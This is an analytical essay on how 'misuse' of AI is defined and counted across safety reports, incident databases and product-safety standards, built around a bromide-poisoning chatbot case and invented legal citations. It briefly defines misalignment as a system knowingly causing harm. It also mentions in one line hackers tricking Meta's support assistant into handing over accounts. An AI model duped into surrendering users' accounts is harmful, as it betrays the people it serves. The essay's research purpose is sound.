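# Benign out-of-scope use and the label of misuse in accounting for AI harm

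## What misuse means, and why the label matters

Benign out-of-scope use occurs when someone who means no harm uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a purpose other than the one its maker offers it for. A medical journal described one case in August 2025. A 60-year-old man had read about the ill effects of table salt, or sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. He consulted OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and by his own account learned from it that bromide could replace chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, and after a day in hospital he began to hallucinate. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that became rare after American regulators removed several bromides from over-the-counter medicines.

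In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed a reporter to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition and users should not rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice. If a question about diet counts as treatment (which is debatable), the man was using ChatGPT outside its intended purpose, but he plainly wished nobody harm. Whether to record his poisoning as misuse of AI, a failure of the chatbot or something else depends on what "misuse" means, and people who write about harm from AI use the word in at least three senses.

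### Purpose, intent and over-reliance

In one sense, misuse is any use of a system outside its intended purpose, whatever the user's motive. The intended purpose is the use the maker describes in the system's instructions, marketing and technical documents. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, an entry in a risk framework for financial firms, uses the term this way. In its main example, a firm tunes a model to write marketing emails, and staff later consult it, with no validation, on legal questions or investments. FINOS calls this misuse even though the staff mean well. They overestimate the model, partly because they credit it with a human expert's understanding. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, likewise put "unintended uses and misuses" under one heading and advised on identifying and managing both. EU law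 has a narrower term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for out-of-scope use that a maker can expect from ordinary human behaviour.

This sense of misuse is awkward because makers write the documents that determine what counts as misuse. OpenAI could add dietary advice to the uses it excludes, and more of its customers would become misusers without changing anything they do.

Writers on AI safety tend to use "misuse" only for cases of bad intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines misuse risks as those in which people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. Its examples are crimes and attacks, such as cloning a voice to trick people into sending money to a supposed relative. By this definition, the man with the bromide did not misuse AI, regardless of what OpenAI's terms say.

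Another sense of misuse comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people interact with automation and sorted it under four terms. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator trusts the automation more than it deserves and so monitors it badly or makes a biased decision. Disuse is neglect of automation that is meant to help, commonly because it has given false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

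Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse shows how an operator's mistake can begin with the designer. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of real faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. If only one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore them is behaving fairly sensibly, because the designer failed to account for how rare the fault was. Parasuraman and Riley treat over-reliance in a similar way. They found that how well people monitor a machine depends on their workload, on how reliable and consistent the machine is, and on how visibly it displays its state. Operators control little of this. They add that abuse by designers and managers can promote misuse by operators. They use "misuse" to describe what the operator did, without settling whose fault it was.

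Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, kept this sense and said explicitly that misuse covers failures people bring about "inadvertently". One of their cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is a standard case of misuse as over-reliance, and just as clearly a case of malfunction, but the crew were using the system for its intended purpose. People can also go outside a system's intended purpose without over-relying on it, as when an accountant asks a marketing model a tax question and then checks every line of the answer.

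The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment that found the same tendency in people using AI. The 2,784 participants did annotation work with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Users bring their own attitudes to the work, but the interface's designer decides how much effort a correction takes.

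### Intent against scope

Cases fall into four kinds, depending on the user's intent and the scope of the use. The bank example below adapts the one from FINOS, and the other three draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| | Inside the intended purpose | Outside the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign intent** | A bereaved passenger asks an airline's customer-service chatbot about reduced fares, and the chatbot cites a policy that does not exist. | Bank staff ask a marketing-email model for legal advice. |
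| **Harmful intent** | A fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to imitate an executive and obtain a money transfer. | An attacker takes a tool for making molecules less toxic and reworks it to make them more toxic. |

The passenger's question was not misuse by purpose or by intent, because the passenger asked the right tool an ordinary question and got a wrong answer. The attacker with the molecule tool is a misuser under both definitions, though the known example so far is a demonstration, not an attack. The fraudster is also a misuser under both, provided the purpose-based definition is read sensibly. A voice-cloning tool is made to clone voices, but makers offer such tools for lawful cloning and generally forbid fraud in their terms.

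The bank staff are misusing the model if misuse is defined by purpose, but not if it is defined by intent. Theirs is the only cell whose label depends on which of the two definitions is used.

Over-reliance does not fit on the grid, because it concerns how much someone trusts an output, not what they wanted or which tool they picked. It can occur in either benign cell, but it is probably more common in the out-of-scope one, since people who do not know a tool's limits cannot adjust their trust to them. All this makes "misuse" easy to misunderstand. A writer can say that the bank staff misused the tool and mean only that they went outside its documented purpose, while a reader understands that they were careless, or worse.

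### Roles, and the uses of a label

Three kinds of party recur in these cases. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority, like the airline or the bank. A user is a person who uses it privately, like the passenger or the man with the bromide.

In the bromide case, there was no deployer between OpenAI and the man. The bank's employees act for the deployer, the bank itself, which could have trained them, restricted the tool or tested the model on legal work before anyone relied on it. "User misuse" is a poor description of a practice that an employer allowed. There may also be more than one provider. If the bank's model came from a firm that adapted another company's general-purpose model, legal advice could fall outside the adapting firm's documented purpose but within the original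 developer's.

Harm accounting is the practice of recording harmful events, sorting them by cause and assigning responsibility for them, and each step needs something different from a label. Counting mainly needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way. If one database files benign out-of-scope use under misuse and another files it under system failure, nobody can compare their totals. Explaining an event usually takes more than one cause. The Royal Majesty had a faulty navigation system and a crew that did not intervene, and a record of only one of these would be of little help to the next ship. Assigning responsibility means judging who ought to have acted differently, and perhaps who should pay. "Misuse" suggests blame, so a coder who chooses it only to keep the count consistent has also hinted at who was responsible.

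The bromide case illustrates how the label can affect where an investigator places responsibility and which remedy follows. An investigator who calls it misuse focuses on the man's breach of the terms, and the remedy is a clearer warning, better-informed users or tighter limits on access. An investigator who calls it a malfunction focuses on the model's wrong output, which engineers at OpenAI should correct. An investigator who calls it a design defect also focuses on OpenAI, but on a design decision rather than an error. On this view, the system worked as its designers built it, but they should have built it differently, for instance so that it asks why someone wants to replace chloride before it answers. The remedy is a redesign, possibly with compensation for the injured man.

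The evidence does not settle which of these is right. The man's doctors never saw his conversation, but they asked ChatGPT 3.5 the question themselves. It is one of the two older versions he is likely to have used. Live Science reported that the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning, and that the chatbot did not ask why they wanted to know. The doctors also noted that bromide can probably replace chloride in cleaning, so the answer he received may not have been false, which weakens the case for malfunction. The lack of a warning or a question about purpose supports a complaint about design, but the evidence for this is an informal retest of one version. The terms of use may well exclude what he did, which supports the label of misuse, but there is no sign that he had read them.

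### Where AI safety classifications put the benign case

AI safety researchers have their own ways of classifying harm, designed mainly to match countermeasures to dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, distinguishes four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will lead to harm, and the user neither requested nor intended the harm. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

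The man with the bromide intended no harm, so his case is not misuse on this scheme. It looks most like a mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that jokes about death because it has no information that the user is at a funeral. If the man never mentioned food, the bromide answer was the same sort of error. If he did mention it, but training had rewarded quick answers over questions, the cause would be in the system or its training. Shah and colleagues would count that as misalignment, since they stretch "knowing" to cover any such cause. Either way, the classification does not depend on whether he used the system outside its intended purpose.

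Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their work because they are concerned with harm that would significantly damage humanity, and they think ordinary safety engineering makes mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause it. That seems reasonable for their purpose, but the remedies they list for mistakes fit benign out-of-scope use rather badly. They suggest more capable systems, staged deployment, "shields" that check an action before it takes effect, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Keeping a system out of dangerous settings works when the developer or deployer chooses the setting, but in benign out-of-scope use the user chooses it, at home, and nobody else may know.

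The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Elements of benign out-of-scope use appear in all three categories. The report lists invented legal citations and misleading medical advice under malfunctions, as reliability problems. It lists automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. Even the pages on malicious use include people who become dependent on chatbots without anyone intending it. If someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice without checking it, the advice would therefore count as a malfunction and the failure to check it as a systemic risk.

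The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user", but in out-of-scope use those two intentions differ. OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT to treat illness, so when a user wants treatment, ChatGPT can fail badly at something the user intended but OpenAI did not. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters". Read literally, this would make the bank's legal advice a malfunction, whereas FINOS calls it misuse.

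Neither classification is presented as complete, and the categories in both may overlap and leave things out. The technology adds to the difficulty. A marketing-email model has a fairly clear purpose, and drafting a loan agreement is well outside it. General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task, often in settings so varied that developers cannot anticipate and test every use. For a chatbot that will answer almost any question, the limits of the intended purpose may be stated only in the terms of service, and a user can exceed them without noticing.

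## How incident databases classify benign misuse

Researchers who count harm from AI mostly use three public databases, and a case of benign out-of-scope use can enter all three before anyone decides whether it was misuse.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected cases since November 2020. Its editors build each entry from published reports, mostly journalism, and the project's own description compares it to the accident records that transport authorities keep. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Under this definition, a self-driving car running a red light counts as an incident even if it hits nobody.

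People also review each entry in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the repository covers sudden events that become publicly known as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and that cause or could cause harm. The third database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's software gathers news reports and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential harm a "hazard".

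Under the OECD's definition, an incident occurs when the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms, including injury to health, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. Because either use or malfunction is enough, someone recording the bromide case need not settle whether the chatbot malfunctioned or the man used it badly. The definition also doesn't require the use to be proper. Globaia reads "use" as covering misuse outside the intended purpose, whether intentional or not, and the wording allows that. The AIID and AIAAIC definitions don't require a finding of fault either.

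Coders label the entries afterwards. The AIID hosts several classification schemes on the assumption, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme, the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by the resulting harm and separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Coders record what the system was meant to do, which technique it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each answer as known or potential.

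The MIT AI Risk Repository supplies two more schemes. Slattery and colleagues designed them to classify risks, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker now applies them to incidents. The causal scheme records which entity caused the harm (a human, an AI system or something else), whether that entity intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Benign out-of-scope use fits best under human, unintentional and post-deployment, but so does a slip by someone using a system as its maker intended, because none of the three fields records the system's intended purpose.

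MIT's other scheme divides harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Domain 4, "malicious actors and misuse", covers fraudsters. The man with the bromide belongs in subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", which is part of a domain on how people interact with computers. A reader who takes the total for domain 4 as a count of all misuse will therefore leave him out.

### Six mechanisms, and a case set aside

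In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET report, Hoffmann (2025) categorized the ways harm comes about, drawing on more than 200 AIID incidents that CSET had already annotated. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by over half since the work began in 2023, so she then tested the categories on 200 randomly chosen incidents.

Three of her six mechanisms involve an intention to harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful task. In misuse, the user uses a system to cause harm the developer didn't intend. The third is a cyberattack on the AI system. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which arises when someone deploys a working system in a setting that doesn't suit it.

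Hoffmann acknowledges that misuse can be benign, as when students have AI do their homework and may harm their own learning, but she limits her discussion to malicious misuse. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves benign misuse without its own category, so coders have to classify it under one of the unintentional mechanisms.

Integration harm is caused by a mismatch between a system and its context, but the category seems to fit benign out-of-scope use poorly. In one of Hoffmann's cases, a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks matched shifts to predicted trade and left workers with short notice and hours that varied dramatically from week to week. Starbucks was using that tool for its intended purpose. Hoffmann also reserves the category for systems that function as intended and that nobody is misusing. When bank staff ask a marketing model for legal advice, the context is wrong, but the likely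 harm comes from a wrong answer, so it is hard to say that the model functioned as intended.

Over-reliance fits better under failures of human oversight. Hoffmann describes an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take to prove their competence. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings, which should have raised doubts about its accuracy. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions. ETS had assigned those reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has no such job, so calling their over-reliance a failure of oversight seems a stretch.

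In the random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism, and 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design. An incident could have several mechanisms, so these counts can overlap. Hoffmann judged that someone meant harm in all 48, but she could not tell whether a user had abused an ordinary model or a developer had built one for the purpose, because outsiders can rarely see which model is behind a system.

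Some of the 89 cases may well involve benign out-of-scope use. Hoffmann infers from AI failures that existing tests are inadequate or that developers and deployers neglect them, and she says this inference assumes that people followed the developers' instructions. If they did not, the inference fails, because a developer may have tested a system thoroughly for its intended purpose but never for the use that caused the harm. Hoffmann does not say how many of the 89 cases meet this assumption.

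### Improper use and unanticipated use

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, gives users more room to stray from a system's purpose. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded all 499 generative AI incidents they found in the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it compiles its entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

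They assigned each incident every "failure mode" that applied, meaning a way in which a system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it cause harm. They counted 301 use-related failures, 118 in development and evaluation, 112 in design and 9 in release. Of the use-related failures, 198 involved malicious use. Another 80 involved "undisclosed or unwelcome use", where someone used generative AI although others expected human work, as when magazines received large numbers of machine-written stories. In 7 cases of "contested use", it was unclear whether anyone had used AI.

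The remaining use-related category, "improper use", covers 23 incidents and comes closest to benign misuse. It applies when the task requires professional training or a licence, or is subject to industry standards, and the user also fails to review the output properly. Neither condition refers to the maker's intended purpose. A lawyer who fails to check the output of a product sold for legal research therefore meets both conditions despite using it as intended, while a lonely teenager who uses a homework tool for company meets neither. In the bromide case, treating oneself through diet arguably calls for training, but the man had none to help him review the answer, so "fails to properly review" sounds harsh.

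Under "unanticipated use," Li and colleagues instead fault the developer for failing to foresee a plausible use of the system. They count this as a failure of release and record 6 incidents of it. The bank's legal question could go under either category, depending on whether the coder thinks the staff should have checked the answer or the provider should have expected the question. Because the coders could assign several failure modes, they could have recorded both.

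Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases and said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. They use her case as evidence that the public needs to know more about AI. Her statement could also support a complaint against the developer, but their category for such complaints, "lack of transparency about model's capabilities/limitations", has only 3 incidents.

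The counts of 23 against 6 and 3 don't establish that users are more often at fault than developers. Li and colleagues looked for the issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, and the user is usually the last person to act before it occurs. Press reports also skew the count toward users, because a reporter can find out that a lawyer didn't check a citation much more easily than what a company considered before it released a product. Li and colleagues expect design and development problems to be underreported.

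The misuse share in their figures depends on how misuse is defined. If only malice counts, the share is 198 of 499 incidents, or 40 percent. Adding improper use raises it to 221, or 44 percent, if no incident has both codes. The four use-related codes add up to 308, seven more than the category's total of 301. If that total counts each incident once, as it appears to, at most seven incidents can be both malicious and improper, so the combined figure is at least 214, or 43 percent.

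Not every use-related failure is misuse. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay breaks the teacher's rules, but writing essays is one of the chatbot's intended uses. Counting all use-related failures as misuse would give an inflated figure of 301 of 499, or 60 percent.

A count based strictly on purpose would also have to drop some malicious cases. Li and colleagues found many incidents of fake sexual images made without the subject's consent, and some of the tools involved exist to produce them. A person who uses such a tool means harm but stays within its purpose, so by that definition it isn't misuse. Hoffmann would call it harm by design. Li and colleagues don't count these cases, and if there are more than about two dozen, a purpose-based share would be lower than the malice-based one. The 40 and 44 percent figures are close because the second adds only 23 incidents to the first's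 198, so their similarity doesn't show that the two definitions nearly agree.

### Misuse as any departure from purpose

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, ask about purpose directly. They merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026 to compare them with the AI risks that companies disclose to American investors. One language model coded every incident, with a supporting quotation for each label, and a second coded a tenth of them as a check. On 100 incidents, the first model agreed closely with a human, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). Their label-by-label comparison of the two models covers the type of risk, the victim and the companies involved, but not the question about purpose.

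The coder first writes a clause stating what the provider says the system is for, then compares this with the use that led to the harm. If someone used the system for its evident purpose, the incident is "within purpose", even when the harm came from an error, a bias or a bad design. If someone used it in a way that doesn't fit that purpose, the incident is "misuse", and the coder records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible for that use. "Unclear" is only for incidents where the reports do not show how anyone used the system. The coder does not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which Allmendinger and colleagues treat as a legal question.

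This is the clearest treatment of scope in the three studies because it separates purpose from both malice and performance. But under this rule, the bank's staff receive the same label as an attacker who reworks a tool for making safe molecules, and a use that nobody could have expected receives the same label as one the maker sees every day. That may be acceptable for counting incidents, but "misuse by user" still suggests blame, and Allmendinger and colleagues left out whether the maker could have expected the use, the question that bears most on the maker.

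The rule is also hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. The question about chloride was within purpose if ChatGPT is "evidently for" answering questions, but it was arguably misuse if the coder goes by OpenAI's terms. Coders may use only the database records and the articles linked to them, and they should prefer a quotation that attributes the purpose to the provider. So the code could depend on whether a journalist asked the company for comment, as one did in the bromide case.

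The same study also uses "misuse" to mean deliberate harm. Allmendinger and colleagues assign each incident to one of MIT's 24 subdomains, and 3,828 incidents, or 43 percent, fall in domain 4, malicious actors and misuse. In borderline cases, they choose domain 4 if a person deliberately used AI to harm, and the domains for misinformation or system failure if the system went wrong on its own. Neither criterion quite fits benign misuse, in which a person does something unwise without meaning harm and the system often contributes an error. None of their rules for borderline cases mentions subdomain 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use. Benign cases are probably scattered among 5.1, false or misleading information (3.1) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3).

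Combining the purpose and domain labels could help identify benign out-of-scope use, which neither label identifies alone. An incident labelled "misuse" by purpose but placed outside domain 4 is a good candidate, unless it is an attack on an AI system, which has its own subdomain. The paper reports no totals for the purpose label or for who misused the system. The dataset released with it, the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), has fields for both, so the count needs no new coding.

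The subdomain a coder chooses affects how an incident compares with company filings. For 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could check whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. In the best-covered group of risk types, which includes false or misleading information, companies had never disclosed the risk in 30 to 42 percent of incidents. The range was 55 to 64 percent in the group that includes overreliance and unsafe use. If a listed company's chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, a coder who blames the advice places the incident among risks that companies usually disclose, while blaming the user's trust places it among risks they more often leave out. Disclosure also varies by company. Tesla discloses the risks of relying on its driver assistance, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap say little about reliance on their chatbots.

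### One false citation under each scheme

Suppose a lawyer asks a general-purpose chatbot for precedents, and the chatbot invents a case. The lawyer cites it in a court filing without checking it, but doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The judge can't find the case, and the press reports the incident. The table gives the most likely coding of this incident under each scheme.

| Scheme | Likely coding | Misuse? |
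|---|---|---|
| AIID and AIAAIC definitions | An incident, if someone suffered or nearly suffered harm | No finding needed |
| OECD definition | An incident if it violated rights or caused another listed harm; a hazard if it only might have | No finding needed |
| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm if the client or opponent lost money; intangible if only the fairness of the case suffered | Depends on harm, not misuse |
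| GMF | A goal, a technique and a technical cause, the cause probably marked "potential" | Main concern is technical failure |
| MIT causal fields | AI or human; unintentional; post-deployment | No separate field |
| MIT domains | False or misleading information (3.1), or overreliance and unsafe use (5.1) | Not in domain 4 |
| Hoffmann | AI failure and failure of human oversight | No |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination and improper use | A use-related failure, but not a malicious one |
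| Allmendinger and colleagues | False or misleading information | Depends on the stated purpose |

Li and colleagues coded several real cases of this sort as both hallucination, meaning that the system presented something false as fact, and improper use, because the court held the user at least partly responsible for not checking. In their view, the harm would not have occurred without both failures. This is the most useful treatment in the table, because each code identifies a point where someone could have prevented the harm. People trying to reduce hallucinations and people training lawyers can both find the case.

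When an AI system invents a case and a lawyer files it, a scheme that permits only one answer leaves out one of their contributions. In MIT's causal fields, the coder has to decide whether the AI system or the lawyer caused the harm, so two coders could agree on every fact and still disagree about the entity. Under the rules of Allmendinger and colleagues, content that is simply wrong counts as false or misleading information, so the risk type doesn't reflect the lawyer's role. A separate field for human involvement records the lawyer as someone who approved a draft before it took effect.

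Their question about purpose could be answered either way. If the reports show the provider presenting the chatbot as a research assistant, the use was within purpose and the invented case was a product error. If the reports quote terms that tell customers not to rely on the chatbot for legal work, the use was misuse. The responsible party can also vary. A lawyer at work is a deployer under the AI Act's definition, which Allmendinger and colleagues adopt, while a person who brings a claim without a lawyer may be a private user. A table of misuse by party would list the two separately, even if the same chatbot invented the same case for both.

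Sidhu and colleagues see little problem with having many taxonomies, since different schemes are used to answer different questions and a database can host several at once. They worry more about conflicting definitions of an incident, because the definition can determine what companies must legally report. The false citation partly supports their view. CSET can record the lost money while GMF records the technical cause, but problems arise when two schemes use the same word, such as "misuse", for different things.

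### What the counts leave out

Weaknesses in the incident records would affect even a perfect classification scheme. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. A rise in recorded misuse could come from a change in any of them. They add that databases built from news tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

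Benign misuse is often gradual and undramatic, so it can go unreported. An invented citation in a court filing is discovered because the opposing side and the judge have reason to check it, and they do so in public. If an employee pastes a chatbot's bad advice into an internal memo, nobody may notice, and the employee may have good reason to keep quiet. Li and colleagues expect people to conceal unsanctioned use at work and in universities, so it rarely reaches a database however common it is. Their 23 cases of improper use, under 5 percent of the total, are therefore a poor measure of how often it happens. Deepfakes of celebrities and politicians, by contrast, attract news coverage, which probably raises the malicious share of recorded cases.

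Database entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, which represented two cases. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the twelve described single cases or safety tests, but three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty for editors. A system with millions of users can fail many of them in nearly the same way, and the AIID has proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. If thousands of people misunderstand a chatbot's limits in the same way, a single entry makes this look like one person's mistake rather than a possible problem with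 the product.

Evidence about intent is often missing, and coders fill the gap with different defaults. Hoffmann regards intention as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and recklessness to deliberate harm. Because she lacks access to companies' internal decisions, she treats doubtful cases as unintentional. For harm, Li and colleagues assume the worst when a report doesn't show whether any occurred. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues count harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm. Each of these rules is defensible, but they can produce different records from the same article. GMF's practice of marking an answer as known or potential would be just as useful for intent, since it would let coders record a use as "probably benign".

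The databases' fields for responsible parties also need care. After hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, the AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Anyone who uses the AIID's deployer field to measure how often organisations cause harm with AI will therefore count some attackers too. Allmendinger and colleagues ignored such fields and worked out the roles from the news articles.

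Nobody has applied any of the AIID's hosted taxonomies to the whole database. In September 2024, when it held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET codes and 188 with GMF codes. Sidhu and colleagues reported in July 2026 that coverage was still partial. The incidents CSET annotated were not a random selection, so a percentage calculated from them is not a sound estimate for the whole database.

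## Foreseeable misuse in product-safety standards and the EU AI Act

Incident coders mostly look at what a user did, while product-safety engineers begin with what the maker could have expected users to do, a question Allmendinger and colleagues left to lawyers. A ladder manufacturer knows that some customers will stand on the top step whatever the label says. Safety engineers design for this, as they do for rain. If the ladder tips over when someone stands there, it may have a design problem even though the customer ignored the instructions.

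Standards bodies have turned this attitude into definitions and procedures. EU lawmakers adopted much of both in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

### Foreseeable misuse, use error and abnormal use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) for committees that write safety standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of user, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Intended use is use that follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of use. According to another note, people in consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover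 both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Combining the two loses little, since the supplier has to deal with both.

ISO 14971:2019, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has almost the same definition and adds that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Manufacturers have to document a device's intended use and foreseeable misuse as part of their risk analysis. Foreseeable misuse is therefore among the problems a manufacturer has to consider, whereas in news reports the word "misuse" tends to move attention from the manufacturer to the user.

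IEC 62366-1 (2015), which covers the usability of medical devices, divides what users do into normal use and abnormal use. Normal use means operating the device according to its instructions, or according to generally accepted practice if it comes without any. The standard calls mistakes in normal use "use errors". These are acts or omissions that lead to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, for reasons other than a device malfunction. The committee preferred "use error" to the more familiar "user error" because such mistakes can come from a poor match between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings as well as from carelessness, much as Parasuraman and Riley found with operators of automated systems.

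Abnormal use, such as sabotage, is a conscious, intentional violation of normal use that is also beyond any further reasonable means of controlling the risk through the user interface. A nurse who knowingly skips a step in the instructions has violated normal use. But if the manufacturer could reasonably change the interface to prevent this, her act is not abnormal use under the standard, and the manufacturer is still responsible even though she acted intentionally.

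### Safer design first, warnings last

A manufacturer that finds an unacceptable risk has to consider remedies in a fixed order. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes the three steps of Guide 51: "inherently safe design", then "guards and protective devices", then "information for end users". ISO 14971 sets the same order for medical devices. The ranking reflects how much each remedy depends on the user. A safe design works even when the user is tired or badly trained, whereas a warning helps only if the user reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment.

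An infusion pump grips a tube running from a bag of medicine and lets the drug into the patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose the instructions clearly tell nurses to close a clamp on the tube before lifting it out of the pump. A nurse who means no harm forgets the clamp when she lifts the tube out to help a patient change a gown, and gravity empties the bag into the patient.

The manufacturer first identifies this sequence of events and estimates the risk, which Guide 51 defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If nurses in one hospital lift out 200 tubes a day and forget the clamp once in every 10,000 removals (invented figures), there will be an accident about every 50 days. Some of the accidents will be fatal, so the manufacturer can't accept the risk.

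The manufacturer's best remedy is to redesign the tube with a clip that shuts automatically when the tube leaves the pump. If a redesign cannot remove enough of the risk, the manufacturer adds a protective measure, such as an alarm that sounds when someone opens the pump while the clamp is open. Labels and training come last. In the invented hospital, a label that halves the number of lapses would lengthen the interval between accidents from 50 days to 100, while a clip that fails once in 1,000 times would lengthen it to 50,000 days, or about 137 years.

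The manufacturer then checks whether the clip has created a new hazard, for instance by jamming shut and cutting off the drug. It also judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the measures. If this is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer can go ahead only if the medical benefit outweighs the risk. After the pump goes on sale, the manufacturer has to collect reports of what happens and revisit its analysis.

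The forgotten clamp was a use error and clearly the manufacturer's concern. Other events on the same ward are harder to classify. A nurse might mistakenly connect a bag of liquid food to the pump and send it into a vein. Feeding is outside the pump's purpose, but the mistake is predictable when several similar tubes surround one bed, and the manufacturer can prevent it with connectors that don't fit each other. Another nurse, who has read the warning, might deliberately violate the instructions by taping the clip open to empty the bag before her shift ends. If a different clip would prevent this at reasonable cost, the manufacturer still has a duty to act. Under the usability standard, that duty ends only when no reasonable change to the interface would have stopped the person, as with a poisoner who takes the pump apart. Even then, the manufacturer should consider protections other than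 the interface.

What counts as foreseeable misuse changes as the manufacturer learns how people use the device. The manufacturer may not have expected anyone to tape the clip open, but after ten hospitals report it, the practice is foreseeable. Compensation law separately determines whether an injured patient can recover money.

Medical-device standards are not required for a general chatbot, but they rank remedies, and they would place the terms that OpenAI's spokesperson cited in the bromide case last, after any change to the chatbot itself.

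### The AI Act's definitions and duties

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) of the AI Act. Intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13), which Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reproduces, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, whether or not they use AI.

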